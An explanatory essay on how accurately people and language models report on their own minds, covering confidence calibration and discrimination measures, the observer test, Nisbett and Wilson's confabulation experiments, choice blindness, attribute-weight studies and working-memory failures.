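# The limits of introspection in people and in AI systems

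## What introspection is and how its accuracy is measured

A driver asks for directions, hears six turns and feels sure of remembering them all, but by the third junction has forgotten the rest. The driver overestimated how much fits into working memory, the small store that holds information in mind for seconds while a person uses it, and could not tell this while listening. People make similar mistakes about much else in their own minds, and psychologists have studied these mistakes for decades. More recently, computer scientists have begun to ask whether AI systems that talk about themselves have any better grounds for what they write.

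Introspection is forming a judgement about one's own current or very recent mental states or processing in a way that isn't open to an outside observer. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Introspection* (2010), few philosophers of mind would use the word unless the judgement concerns one's own mind, rather than the outside world or someone else's mind, and concerns what is happening now or happened a moment ago. Mulling over why a relationship ended last month isn't introspection in this sense, because the events are too far in the past. A woman who learns from a mirror that she looks angry isn't introspecting either, because anyone else in the room could have learned it the same way.

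A self-report is any statement a person or system makes about itself, whether or not it comes from introspection. Someone who says she likes Thai food may have inferred this from how often she drives across town to get it. Metacognition is judging and steering one's own thinking, as when a student rates her confidence in each exam answer and goes back to the ones she is unsure of. Confabulation is a sincere but false explanation of oneself, based on inference rather than access to the real cause. People who unknowingly act on a hypnotist's suggestion sometimes give an ordinary motive for what they did. Asking them to be honest will not help, because they already believe their explanation.

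Privileged access is information about a person or system that is available to it but not to an observer with the same outside evidence. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a person with privileged access as better placed than anyone else to learn about her own mental states. She can still be wrong. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates this with a kaleidoscope analogy developed from the philosopher Crispin Wright. The person looking into the kaleidoscope is the obvious one to ask about the colours, but may be colour-blind without knowing it, and someone familiar with the design may know better what symmetry the pattern has. Descartes and many later philosophers held that at least some judgements about one's own mind cannot be false, but no major philosopher now claims this for judgements about the causes of one's own decisions.

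### What a self-report can be about

Self-knowledge involves several kinds of judgement, not a single ability that a person has more or less of. A shopper who explains why she chose one brand over another is describing the process behind a choice. The driver at the roadside judged the capacity of his mind. A man who claims to know how a refrigerator keeps food cold is judging how well he understands it.

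Researchers have to check these claims in different ways. For the shopper, an experimenter needs to find out what really caused the choice, usually by changing one thing for some shoppers but not others and comparing their choices. A memory test can check the driver's claim. The man with the refrigerator can write out his explanation for an engineer to grade.

The claims also differ in how much introspection could contribute at its best. A choice is an event, and if it was made a moment ago, a person might in principle be able to introspect on its causes. A person can't directly observe a capacity, such as a limit of four or six turns, because it is not an event. He has to estimate it from past experience and from how easy the listening feels. Understanding falls somewhere between, since a person can try to run through an explanation silently and see where it breaks down.

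Success at one kind of introspection does not imply success at another. The Stanford entry notes that there is no guarantee that one mechanism serves all the things people try to introspect. Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson, the psychologists best known for criticizing people's explanations of their own choices, still allowed that people can know their current sensations and attitudes with "near certainty". Similarly, someone who explains her choices badly may be a very good judge of which exam answers she got right.

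### Overestimation and discrimination

Confidence ratings are the easiest self-reports to score. A person answers a question and states how likely the answer is to be right, and the experimenter marks the answer. With enough questions, the experimenter can measure the accuracy of the ratings in two different ways.

Overestimation is believed performance minus actual performance. With a rating for every answer, that comes to:

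Overestimation = mean confidence − proportion correct

*The Trouble With Overconfidence* (Moore and Healy, 2008) gives the example of a student who believes he got five questions right on a ten-question quiz but got three. The paper distinguishes this error from ranking oneself too high against other people and from being too sure that an estimate is precise. Researchers have called all three overconfidence.

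Discrimination is the chance that a randomly picked right answer received higher confidence than a randomly picked wrong one. Ties count as half, as in the formula that *Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026) sets out:

Discrimination = P(C⁺ > C⁻) + ½ P(C⁺ = C⁻)

Here C⁺ is the confidence in a randomly drawn right answer and C⁻ the confidence in a randomly drawn wrong one. A value of 1 means that every right answer is rated above every wrong one, and 0.5 means that the ratings distinguish right answers from wrong ones no better than chance. Researchers usually call this quantity the area under the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve, or AUROC. To draw the curve, they plot the share of right answers rated at or above a cut-off against the share of wrong answers rated at or above it, for every possible cut-off. The area under the curve equals the probability in the formula.

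Suppose Anna and Ben take the same ten-question quiz and happen to give identical answers, six right and four wrong. Only their confidence differs.

| Answer | Mark | Anna's confidence | Ben's confidence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Right | 95% | 50% |
| 2 | Right | 95% | 70% |
| 3 | Right | 90% | 60% |
| 4 | Right | 90% | 50% |
| 5 | Right | 90% | 70% |
| 6 | Right | 80% | 60% |
| 7 | Wrong | 85% | 60% |
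| 8 | Wrong | 80% | 60% |
| 9 | Wrong | 80% | 50% |
| 10 | Wrong | 75% | 70% |

The proportion correct is 0.60. Anna's mean confidence is 0.86, so she overestimates by 0.26. Ben's is 0.60, so his overestimation is zero.

To measure discrimination, we pair each of the six right answers with each of the four wrong ones, which makes 24 pairs. A pair scores one point if the right answer has the higher confidence and half a point if the two are tied. Anna's first five right answers all have higher confidence than the four wrong ones, so they score 20 points. Her sixth, at 80%, is below answer 7, level with answers 8 and 9, and above answer 10, which adds 2 points. Her discrimination is 22/24, or about 0.92. Ben's two right answers at 70% score 3.5 points each, the two at 60% score 2 each, and the two at 50% score half a point each. His discrimination is 12/24, or 0.50, the same as if he had written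 60% beside every answer.

Whether Anna or Ben is the better judge depends on what the judgement is for. Anna's ratings are more useful for deciding which answers to recheck, because everything she rated at 90% or above is right, while Ben's are more useful for predicting whether the total will reach the pass mark. Anna's fault is also much easier to correct from outside. Subtracting 26 points from each of her ratings removes her overestimation and keeps their order, and therefore her discrimination, the same, but no such correction exists for Ben.

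Fleming and Lau (2014), in *How to measure metacognition*, describe a clearer example of the same kind, in which a person reports 90% confidence in every right answer and 80% in every wrong one, but gets only 60% right. Her overestimation is 0.26, like Anna's, and her discrimination by the formula above is a perfect 1. They also note that many studies cannot separate overestimation from poor discrimination. If a researcher asks people once to rate their memory from 1 to 10 and compares the rating with a test score, a large gap might come from a general habit of giving high ratings or from a real inability to notice one's own failures.

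AI systems show the same split. *Decision and System One models in rheumatology* (2026) reports that one system reached a discrimination of 0.811 on medical examination questions, although its stated probabilities missed its actual success rate by about 33 percentage points on average. Another system gave its chosen answers a mean probability of 71.6%, but only 9.6% of them were right. *The Metacognitive Profile Atlas* (Cacioli, 2026) tested 33 language models on 1,500 multiple-choice questions, though some models completed only part of the set, and found discrimination ranging from 0.498, which is no better than chance, to 0.806.

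Both measures vary with the difficulty of the task, which is a weakness when comparing people or tasks. People tend to overestimate their scores on hard quizzes and underestimate them on easy ones. Moore and Healy explain this as the result of sensible guessing rather than vanity. A person who expects to score 5 out of 10, and has only a vague sense of how she did, will sensibly guess somewhere between that sense and 5. Her guess will usually be too high if she scored 2 and too low if she scored 9. An overestimate on a hard test is therefore weak evidence of a special flaw in self-knowledge.

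Discrimination also depends on how well the person does the task. Someone who is guessing can't tell lucky hits from misses, so confidence ratings separate right answers from wrong ones less well on a task the person can barely do. Fleming and Lau recommend comparing people with an ideal judge who performs the task equally well. They call the resulting ratio metacognitive efficiency. A value of 0.7 means that 30% of the evidence behind the decisions was lost when the person judged them.

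### The observer test

Good scores on either measure don't show where the confidence came from. Anna may have based hers on something she sensed about her own memory as she answered, or on the fact that questions 7 to 10 were about obscure rivers, which anyone reading the quiz could have noticed.

The observer test separates these possibilities. Researchers give an outsider the evidence available to others, such as the questions and Anna's answers, and ask the outsider to predict the same thing Anna was asked to judge. If the outsider does as well as Anna, her report is not evidence of privileged access. Psychologists have applied the same logic to explanations of choices by comparing the reasons people give for their own choices with observers' guesses.

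A tie in this test does not prove that Anna lacks access. She may have had inside information and ignored it, or the quiz may have been so easy that both she and the stranger scored near the top. A win for Anna does not prove that she has access either, because she has watched herself take quizzes for years and the stranger has not. A friend with a good memory could know her track record too. Researchers can never quite equalise the outside evidence between people, but they can come much closer with AI systems, which is one reason the test has become so prominent in AI research.

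### What a language model is

A language model is a neural network trained to predict text, and developers build chatbots and AI agents from such networks. Software cuts the input text into words and pieces of words. The network turns each piece into a long list of numbers, transforms those numbers through many layers, and produces a probability for every possible next piece. The software picks one piece, adds it to the text and runs the network again. A setting called temperature controls how often the software picks a piece other than the most likely one.

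A language model's activations are the numbers its network computes while producing text. They are the closest thing the model has to inner states, and users never see them. Many models also write a chain of thought, which is reasoning text that comes before the answer. The network generates this text one piece at a time, just as it generates the answer, so the text is output and not a direct view of the activations. Experiments are needed to find out whether it describes the computation that led to the answer.

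Language models are trained to predict enormous amounts of human writing, in which people often explain their motives, doubt their memories and describe their moods. A model can learn from this to write sentences like "I chose this because it felt right" whether or not it can observe anything about itself, so its fluency in describing itself is poor evidence of whether it can introspect.

An observer test avoids the problem of fluent self-reports, but someone has to decide what the observer may see. A researcher with full access to a model can read every activation, so in that sense nothing in the model is private. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) limits the observer to behaviour and looks for information that behaviour alone does not reliably reveal. *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* (Song, Lederman and colleagues, 2025) instead limits the observer's computation.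 Under its definition, a model introspects if it obtains information about its internal states more reliably than an outsider could with the same amount of computation or less.

They proposed this definition as an alternative to a looser one, which requires only that an internal state cause an accurate report of it. They object that the looser definition would count a patient who reads a thermometer and announces a fever as introspecting. To illustrate the difference, they had four models write a sentence and say whether their own sampling temperature was high or low. Whatever the true setting, the models nearly always answered "high" when asked for a "crazy" sentence and "low" when asked for a factual one. They were also no better at judging their own setting than at judging another model's from the same prompt and sentence, and neither kind of judgement beat chance. The experiment tested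 only one setting, in models available in June 2025, so it does not rule out access to other internal states, or access in later models.

Passing the test might not be enough either. In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) accept privileged access as a necessary condition, but also require that the model represent its own states as states, not just use them. They apply this requirement to concept injection, in which researchers add a pattern that stands for a concept to a model's activations and ask whether it notices. They compare this with a model labeling a piece of writing as positive or negative, which nobody calls introspection even though the label comes straight from the model's activations.

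## People explaining their own choices

In a study described in *Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977), 52 passersby in a store, who thought they were answering a consumer survey, chose the best-quality pair from four pairs of nylon stockings and explained their choice. The pairs were identical, but participants preferred the rightmost pair over the leftmost by almost four to one. Nobody mentioned position as a reason. When the interviewers asked directly whether position could have mattered, virtually everyone denied it, and most seemed to find the question strange.

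Nisbett and Wilson found this effect by accident, during a failed attempt to influence shoppers with the smell of the garments. They found it again with 378 people and four nightgowns that actually differed. They aren't sure why it happens, but they guess that people carry over a habit of shopping around, in which they pass up the first things they see in favour of later ones.

Because the stockings were identical, no difference in quality can explain why shoppers chose the right-hand pair so often. The result shows that position affected the group's choices, but it doesn't show which shoppers were affected. With no position effect, about 13 shoppers would have chosen each pair, so some of those who chose the right-hand pair would probably have chosen it anyway, and a few of the denials may have been true. Nisbett and Wilson concede that something else may have mattered more to some shoppers,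 and that some may have denied the effect to avoid looking silly.

Their other experiments have different weaknesses, which makes the overall pattern harder to dismiss. In one, 81 students memorised word pairs such as "ocean–moon" and later had to name a detergent. Across eight sets of words, the pairs raised the rate of expected answers (here, "Tide") from 10% to 20%. Nearly all the students could still recall nearly all the pairs, but they explained their answers by saying that Tide was the best-known brand or that their mothers used it. When asked directly, about a third agreed that the pairs had probably influenced them. But these reports were a poor guide to the pairs' actual effect, since for some words nobody reported an influence, while for others far more people reported one than the pairs could have affected.

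People also named causes that had no detectable effect. Another 152 students read a scene from John Updike's novel *Rabbit, Run* in which a drunken mother accidentally lets her baby drown. Some copies left out a description of the baby's messy crib. The omission made no detectable difference to how moving readers found the scene, yet 86% of those who had read the description said it had increased the impact.

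Nisbett and Wilson admit that they picked situations in which they expected people to be wrong. They add that they were no better at predicting the real effects than their participants were at reporting them. Whether or not this selection skewed the results, the experiments don't measure how often people are wrong about their choices in ordinary life.

### Shared theories about causes

Nisbett and Wilson propose that people explain a choice by judging which causes would plausibly produce it, using theories they share with those around them, rather than by observing the actual causes. For example, a stocking's knit or sheerness seems a more plausible reason to prefer it than its position on a table. Someone who says she enjoyed a party because she liked the people there may only have asked herself why people generally enjoy parties, then checked that her worst enemies weren't there.

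On this account, people can still be right about their reasons. A man who dislikes a stranger for hitting him will give the correct reason, because the blow was easy to notice and is an obvious reason to dislike someone. Nisbett and Wilson expect accurate reports when the real cause is noticeable and plausible and there are few other plausible causes. They also expect an outsider with the same theories to be just as accurate, which is the observer test from the previous section.

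Nisbett and Nancy Bellows ran that test. Women read a long file about an applicant for a job as a crisis counsellor, and the experimenters varied five factors: whether the applicant was attractive, whether she had excellent grades, whether she had spilled coffee over the interviewer's desk, whether she had been in a car accident, and whether the reader expected to meet her. The readers rated the applicant on four qualities and said how much each factor had influenced each rating. Observers who never saw the file answered the same questions from one-line descriptions of the factors.

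| Rating | Correlation of readers' reports with true effects | Correlation of readers' reports with observers' predictions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Intelligence | 0.94 | 0.99 |
| Liking | −0.31 | 0.89 |
| Sympathy | 0.14 | 0.84 |
| Flexibility | 0.11 | 0.77 |

A correlation of 1 means that two sets of numbers rise and fall together perfectly, and 0 means that they have no linear relationship. Most people agree on what ought to count in rating intelligence, and the readers knew what had affected their ratings of it, but the observers knew equally well (0.98). For the other three ratings, the readers' reports were only weakly related to the true effects but still closely matched the observers' guesses.

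That is good evidence that both groups relied on the same theories. It is weaker evidence that the readers had no inside information, because every figure in the table compares averages. The experimenters measured the effect of the spilled coffee by comparing readers whose file included it with readers whose file didn't, so they never measured how much it affected any particular reader. If one reader knew that clumsiness put her off and another knew that she found it endearing, averaging would have hidden what each knew about herself. Each correlation also rests on only five factors.

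### Which reports deserve trust

In *Verbal Reports as Data*, Ericsson and Simon (1980) objected that critics had lumped very different kinds of report together and condemned them all as introspection. In their model, people can accurately report what they are attending to while it is still in short-term memory. Thinking aloud during a task therefore gives good data, and so does answering a question about a specific thought straight afterwards. But when an experimenter asks about something a person never attended to, the person can't remember it and has to infer it.

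"How did you do these tasks?" is a poor question to ask people after a hundred trials, because they must summarize many half-forgotten episodes. "Why?" is risky at any time, because a motive may never have been in working memory. Practice also makes reports worse. In one experiment that Ericsson and Simon discuss, most people who had just learned a list of word pairs could name an earlier word that had helped them. After ten more rounds of practice, fewer could, presumably because they no longer needed the intermediate step.

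People can be extremely accurate when a question asks for something they remember. In one card-sorting experiment, people stated the rule they were following and then placed a card. Ericsson and Simon cite an analysis of 34,408 such trials in which all but 11 placements agreed with the stated rule.

Ericsson and Simon also thought they disagreed with Nisbett and Wilson less than it seemed. Besides sensations and attitudes, Nisbett and Wilson had accepted that people know what they are attending to, what they plan and the intermediate results of their thinking. According to Ericsson and Simon, this is nearly a list of what working memory holds. They complained that the experiments in Nisbett and Wilson's review rarely recorded what participants had attended to, so nobody could tell whether they had anything to report.

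This explains why the shoppers didn't name position, but it doesn't make their answers any more accurate. They could have said they didn't know why they preferred that pair. Instead they denied that position had influenced them and, as far as anyone can tell, meant it. Ericsson and Simon's reply is a good reason to reject the sweeping conclusion that self-reports about thinking are worthless, but it gives us no reason to believe someone who explains a quick preference after the fact.

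*Telling Just What We Know* (2025) goes further and denies that the stocking experiment tested introspection at all. It argues that introspection is properly about the process of deciding, and that researchers were wrong to test people on its causes. A shopper might correctly report that she felt each pair in turn, hesitated between two and chose the last, without knowing that its position had influenced her. The distinction is fair, and nobody asked the shoppers to describe how they decided. But someone who asks a friend why she took a job usually wants to know the cause, so the finding still matters for most explanations people give each other.

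### Explaining a choice one did not make

The stocking experiment could not show that any particular shopper was wrong, but Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005) found a way to do this with a card trick in *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*. The experimenter held up two photographs of women's faces, and the participant pointed to the one they found more attractive. The experimenter laid the photographs face down and slid the chosen one across the table. On some trials, a hidden second card meant that the participant picked up the face they had just rejected. The experimenter immediately asked the participant to explain the choice.

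Each of the 120 participants saw 15 pairs of faces, three of which involved a swap. The researchers dropped two people who had seen how the trick worked, which left 354 swaps. Participants noticed only 46 of them (13%) at the time. After the experiment, the researchers asked increasingly pointed questions, revealed the trick, and let anyone who then claimed to have noticed something pick out the suspicious photographs. Even with these later reports included, participants detected no more than 26% of the swaps.

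Neither haste nor similar-looking faces explains why people missed the swaps. Participants had two seconds, five seconds or as long as they liked to choose. Unlimited time helped, but even then people noticed no more than 27% of swaps on the spot when the faces were dissimilar. Across all conditions, detection was no better for dissimilar pairs than for similar ones. Johansson and colleagues had also run earlier versions on a computer, in which people detected 19% of swaps for abstract patterns, 32% for women's faces and 37% for men's faces. Eye-tracking in the version with men's faces confirmed that people looked at the pictures both before and after choosing.

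Most participants went on to explain the choice they hadn't made. Some cited features that only the swapped face had, such as dark hair when they had chosen a blonde. These explanations must be false, since the face they originally chose lacked those features. Others described the face they had chosen. One participant, for example, praised a woman's smile while holding a photograph of a solemn woman. Many answers were too general to classify because they mentioned features that both faces shared.

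Raters compared explanations given after a swap with explanations of ordinary choices, without knowing which were which. They found no difference in emotion, detail or certainty. Participants questioned their own motives more often after a swap, but did so in only 5% of those reports. The ratings show that a listener can't use confidence or detail to tell a true explanation from a false one. They don't show that people also make up their explanations of ordinary choices, a radical reading that Johansson and colleagues mention, because an honest but mistaken explanation can sound just like a correct one.

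The participants also overestimated their own vigilance. When the researchers described a hypothetical experiment with swapped photographs to those who had noticed nothing, 84% said they would have spotted the switch.

*How something can be said about Telling More Than We Can Know* (Hall, Johansson and colleagues, 2006) presents choice blindness as a continuation of Nisbett and Wilson's work, but the experiments test something slightly different. To notice a swap, a person has to remember which face she chose and compare it with the one in her hand. She can fail at this and still know what drew her to the first face. *Choice blindness in financial decision making* (McLaughlin and Somerville, 2013) provides some evidence that this happens. Of the responses people wrote after missing a swap in a financial choice, 62% still reflected their initial preferences, and only 20% implied a significant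 change of preference.

Claire Petitmengin and colleagues repeated the experiment with photographs, but for some choices an interviewer guided the participant through a detailed description of how he or she had chosen. Participants noticed more of the swaps for those choices. The researchers took this as evidence that people can reach their decision processes with the right help, but a long conversation about a face may also simply make the face easier to remember. Under either explanation, the low detection rates in the original experiment reflect how people behave when nobody has given them a reason to be careful. Johansson and colleagues were sure that most participants would have caught the swaps immediately if they had known to look for them.

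### Choosing homes and films

Long before studies of choice blindness, psychologists had a more direct way to check people's explanations. They inferred from a person's choices how much each consideration had counted, then compared the result with what the person reported. Nisbett and Wilson called such work on stockbrokers and clinical psychologists almost the only evidence they could find that people were at all accurate about what influenced their judgements. They attributed the accuracy to professional training, which had taught these people which factors should count.

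Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025), in *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, revived the method with better models and ordinary Americans. Of the 1,144 participants, 723 made choices and 421 were observers. Each chooser made 100 choices between two options described in a table of nine attributes. In two studies the options were imaginary homes to rent, with attributes such as size, kitchen quality and nearby traffic. In the third they were real films, and participants had to watch the trailer of one they had chosen. The researchers told the choosers to pay attention to how they were choosing, but not that they would have to report on it.

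Afterwards the participants rated how much they had cared about each attribute and answered questions that showed whether they wanted more or less of it. The researchers had to work out the true weights from the choices. In the standard model, the value of a home is a weighted sum of its attributes:

V = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w₉x₉

Here x is the home's score on an attribute, scaled from 0 to 1, and w is the weight that the person gives it, from −1 to 1. A negative weight on traffic means that traffic counts against a home. The probability of choosing home A over home B depends on the difference in value:

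P(A) = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(V_A − V_B)))

The number β measures how consistently the person picks the home with the higher value. Roughly, the fitting procedure finds the weights that make the person's 100 choices most likely.

Suppose a renter called Carla sees homes with only five attributes, and her weights come out as follows.

| Attribute | Weight fitted to Carla's choices | Weight Carla reports |
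| --- | --- | --- |
| Size | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Kitchen | 0.4 | 0.7 |
| Traffic | −0.4 | −0.3 |
| Garden | 0.2 | 0.0 |
| Decor | 0.0 | 0.1 |

The fitted weights come from choices like this one. Home A scores 0.5 higher than home B on size and 0.5 lower on kitchen, and the two are otherwise equal. With the fitted weights, A is worth 0.2 more than B (0.8 × 0.5 − 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2), so Carla would usually choose A. With the weights she reports, A is worth 0.1 less than B (0.5 × 0.5 − 0.7 × 0.5 = −0.1), so she would usually choose B. If Carla keeps choosing the larger home with the worse kitchen, the procedure will give size the larger weight, even though she reports that the kitchen matters more to her.

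To get the correlation, we first subtract each column's average from its entries. Both columns average 0.2, so the fitted weights become 0.6, 0.2, −0.6, 0 and −0.2, and the reported ones become 0.3, 0.5, −0.5, −0.2 and −0.1. The products of matching entries add up to 0.60. The squares of the fitted weights add up to 0.80 and those of the reported weights to 0.64. The correlation is 0.60 / √(0.80 × 0.64), or about 0.84.

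Carla would be a fairly typical participant. The average correlation was 0.80 in the first home study, 0.86 in the second and 0.57 in the film study. Her case also shows that a person can have a high correlation and still be wrong about which attribute mattered most to them.

Some of this accuracy was easy to achieve, because about half the participants in the home studies had chosen on the basis of a single attribute and could earn a perfect correlation just by naming it. In the film study only 15% had done so. Without these people, the averages fall to 0.75 and 0.82 in the home studies and 0.52 in the film study. Morris and colleagues also checked whether the remaining participants were getting credit for knowing which attributes they had ignored. When they kept only each person's three most heavily weighted attributes, the averages were 0.71, 0.80 and 0.42. So people who weighed several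 attributes still knew a good deal about the weights, although noticeably less for films.

They were worse at describing how they had combined the attributes. Only 40% of participants fitted the standard model. The others took one or more of three shortcuts: choosing on one attribute alone, giving equal weight to every attribute they considered, or noting which option was better on an attribute but not by how much. Combining these shortcuts gives six possible methods, including the standard one. Morris and colleagues found that 35% and 36% of participants in the home studies and 47% in the film study reported the right method. Guessing would be right about 17% of the time, so participants had some knowledge of their method, but more than half in every study got at least part of it wrong.

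### Observers and experts

The 421 observers each watched all the choices made by one participant and then answered the same questions about that person. They had to click on every option the chooser had picked and, unlike the choosers, earned a bonus for accuracy. The choosers' average correlation was still higher, by 0.17 for homes and 0.25 for films, which puts the observers at about 0.63 and 0.32. Choosers were also 24% to 35% more likely than observers to name the correct method, though the statistical evidence for this advantage was weaker.

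This contradicts the tie between choosers and observers that Nisbett and Wilson predicted, and it is the most important result in the paper. It is not conclusive evidence of introspection, because a renter may already know from years of flat-hunting that she hates small rooms. Morris and colleagues looked for signs of such knowledge, but people with more experience of these choices were no more accurate about themselves, and observers who resembled their chooser in traits such as age and background were no more accurate about the chooser. Both results are evidence against choosers relying on general knowledge about themselves, but the researchers acknowledge that neither rules it out.

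Morris and colleagues also asked 147 decision scientists who had never heard of the task to predict the results of the home studies. On average, they expected a correlation of 0.44 between reported and fitted weights. Only three predicted 0.80, and nobody went higher. Senior faculty were the most pessimistic, at 0.32. The experts also predicted, on average, that 36% of people would report the right method, which was almost exactly the actual share. They underestimated only the accuracy of the reported weights, so they were not simply dismissive of introspection.

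Individual accuracy varied widely around the average, from near perfect to worse than chance. The researchers tested people's attention and reasoning and used questionnaires to ask how well they thought they understood themselves. None of these measures, including self-rated insight, reliably predicted who would be accurate.

### Why the tasks give opposite results

Both sides in the older dispute could have predicted that renters would report their weights fairly well. Nisbett and Wilson required that the reasons be plausible, and size and traffic are plausible reasons to choose a home. Ericsson and Simon required that people attend to them, and participants probably did, because both were in a table they had to look at for at least seven seconds before each choice. A renter who decided early to put size first only had to remember her own rule. The shoppers had no such rule about position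 and would have found one absurd.

The home and film studies also didn't test whether people notice the influence of position, which the shoppers had missed. Morris and colleagues shuffled the order of the options, excluded anyone who picked the same side on more than 80% of trials, and never asked participants whether the side of the screen had mattered. A participant could score a perfect 1 for her attribute weights and still be as unaware of the effect of position as the shoppers who chose the right-hand stockings.

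The two observer tests gave conflicting results partly because they measured different things. Nisbett and Bellows compared average reports with average effects, which mostly hides anything a person knows only about herself. Morris and colleagues estimated weights for each individual. Renters want different things, and an observer who knows only what people generally want in a home can't know that a particular renter doesn't care about the kitchen.

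Choice blindness differs from both because it involves one quick choice between two strangers' faces, with no list of attributes and perhaps often only a slight preference. *People confabulate with high confidence* links false explanations to decisions that have only weak internal support, and suggests that this could reconcile the findings for and against introspective access. Someone who has just turned down dozens of small homes has much more to remember about why than someone who barely preferred one face.

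Morris and colleagues propose an experiment that would combine the two traditions. Subtle visual cues can change how people weigh attributes, in ways they would find hard to predict. If people who saw such cues could report how their weights had shifted, shared theories and long acquaintance with themselves would not easily explain their success.

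## Memory failures and delays that people do not notice

The driver who had forgotten the directions by the third junction made two mistakes about his memory. He expected to remember six turns, and he didn't notice when he forgot some of them. Psychologists can study both mistakes more directly than they can study explanations of choices, because they can test whether someone remembers a colour just by asking what it was.

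### How much working memory holds

In visual tasks, people can hold about three or four simple items in working memory, such as the colours of a few squares. For a few hundred milliseconds after a crowded picture disappears, they can report many more. But according to *The Spatial and Temporal Construction of Confidence in the Visual Scene* (Graziano and Sigman, 2009), only three or four items are left after a second.

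People typically remember three or four colours from a brief display, but someone who usually remembers three will sometimes remember one or none. Researchers find these bad trials with a whole-report test. Coloured squares appear for 250 milliseconds, the screen goes blank for a second, and the participant then reports the colour of every square, guessing where necessary. If the experimenter asked about only one square, a wrong answer could mean that the participant had forgotten every colour or only that one. A full report gives each trial its own score, which the experimenter can compare with what the participant believed about that trial.

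Researchers disagree about why working memory is limited. Some think it has a fixed number of places, and that items beyond that number are not stored. Others think people spread a limited resource over all the items, so each extra item weakens the memory of the others. Evidence for fixed places came from a study in which people reported up to six items in an order they chose. After the third or fourth item, their answers looked like pure guesses. Oberauer (2022) could not reproduce this result in the four experiments of *Little Support for Discrete Item Limits in Visual Working Memory*. Each experiment tested 24 young adults, and two exactly repeated an original experiment. Only some participants gave answers that looked like guesses. Oberauer suggests that some people choose to guess on hard trials even though they still have a weak memory of the item.

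A very low score may therefore mean that the person's memory held almost nothing, or that she gave up on a faint memory that would have helped her. In both cases, an experimenter can ask whether she knew she had answered badly.

### Failures on single trials

In *Confident failures*, Adam and Vogel (2017) ran four whole-report experiments to test whether people notice their own memory failures. They counted a trial as a failure if the participant got one colour right or none, which is no better than guessing. Depending on the experiment, participants reported whether their mind had wandered, rated how attentive they had been, or marked how confident they were in each colour. People scored lower when they said they had been distracted or unsure, but they recognised only about 28% of their failures.

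Both findings can be true of the same person. Suppose Dana fails 10 of 100 trials. She says she did badly on three of those failures and on five of the other 90 trials. Three of the eight trials she calls bad are failures (38%), compared with seven of the 92 she calls fine (8%). A trial she calls bad is almost five times as likely to be a failure, so her reports contain information about her memory. A study that checked only whether her ratings rose and fell with her scores would make her look fairly self-aware, even though she missed seven of her ten failures.

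People can avoid some of these failures if they have a reason to. *Reducing failures of visual working memory with tailored feedback* (Kozlova and Adam, 2024) describes an earlier experiment in which participants lost points whenever they got fewer than three colours right. This feedback improved their performance, which suggests that some failures are lapses of concentration rather than a fixed limit on what memory can hold. A person who doesn't notice her lapses has no reason to try harder on the next trial unless someone points them out.

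### Bets before a trial and ratings after it

In *Prospective and retrospective awareness of moment-to-moment fluctuations in visual working memory performance*, Kozlova, Adam and Fukuda tested whether people can predict their memory failures and whether they notice them afterwards. Before each trial, participants bet on how many colours they would get right, and they earned nothing if they bet too high. When they gave their answers, they marked the ones they were highly confident in. The two main experiments used four squares and had 87 and 85 participants. A third used six squares and had 89.

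In the six-square experiment, the average bet and the average score were both 3.02 colours, so participants did not overestimate their memory on average. But they had very little idea which trials would go well. The correlation between a person's bets and scores from trial to trial was only 0.10 on average. The correlation for the number of high-confidence answers was higher but still low, at 0.21.

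Correlations this small could be luck, so the researchers shuffled each participant's bets, ratings and scores 10,000 times and recalculated the correlations each time. Only 22 of the 89 participants had bets that matched their scores more closely than 95% of the shuffled versions, compared with 54 whose confidence ratings did. Most people could therefore tell to some extent how a trial had gone, but most could not reliably predict this beforehand.

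It's not surprising that the later judgement was better. Before a trial, a participant knows roughly how well she usually does and perhaps whether she feels tired. Afterwards she has also tried to recall each colour and felt how easily it came to mind. *Metacognition about the past and future* reports the same advantage in a visual judgement task of constant difficulty. It similarly attributes the advantage to people being able to draw on the evidence behind a particular answer once they have given it.

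Even the later ratings missed many memory failures. In the six-square experiment, participants bet too high on about a quarter of trials. The table shows what happened on those trials.

| Average per trial | Three trials before | Trial with too high a bet |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Colours right | 3.12 | 1.76 |
| Bet | 3.07 | 3.23 |
| High-confidence answers | 2.75 | 2.50 |

Scores fell by 1.36 colours, but the number of high-confidence answers fell by only 0.25. By the researchers' count, participants were unaware of 59% of these failures. They were no better at noticing the worst failures, in which they got one colour right or none, and missed 66% of them. Six participants never noticed a failure, and another six noticed every one. A larger working memory didn't seem to help, since in the four-square experiments it did not predict how far a person's confidence fell on a failed trial.

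A trial counts as a failure here only if the bet was higher than the score, so trials with unusually high bets are more likely to be included. The higher bets in the middle row of the table are therefore not evidence that people grow bolder just before they fail. Kozlova and colleagues checked this by simulating participants whose bets had nothing to do with their memory. In the first four-square experiment, the simulated bets rose by 0.26 on failed trials, while the real ones rose by only 0.12, so real participants seem to have had a slight sense that they were about to fail. This selection of trials also explains part of the fall in scores, which was 0.87 colours in the simulation and 1.23 in the real data.

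The same caution applies to another figure from the six-square experiment. Participants bet too high on 99% of the trials on which they got one colour right or none. But any bet of two or more was too high on such a trial, and the average bet was about three. The figure shows that people rarely expected to do so badly, and they could hardly have expected it if they had so little warning.

Participants did react to failures once they were over. In the six-square experiment, scores stayed below their earlier level for two more trials, and participants bet less for three. They received feedback after every trial, so they may just have learned from it that they had done badly. But participants in the second four-square experiment, who received no feedback, also lowered their bets after a failure, so feedback can't be the whole explanation.

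### Confident errors about pictures

Coloured squares are dull and alike, which might make it unusually hard to tell a good memory from a bad one. Sahar, Sidi and Makovski (2020), in *A Metacognitive Perspective of Visual Working Memory With Rich Complex Objects*, used pictures of real objects and never showed the same picture on two trials. In their first experiment, 22 students saw six objects one after another, each in a different place for half a second. The students then said where one of the objects had appeared and rated their confidence from 0 to 100.

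The students chose the right place 44% of the time, compared with about 17% for guessing. They were overconfident about the first four objects in the sequence, but their confidence matched their accuracy for the last two, which they remembered best. This is roughly what we would expect from Moore and Healy's explanation of why people overestimate how well they did on hard quizzes. The students' discrimination was moderately good, at about 0.76 if we ignore ties.

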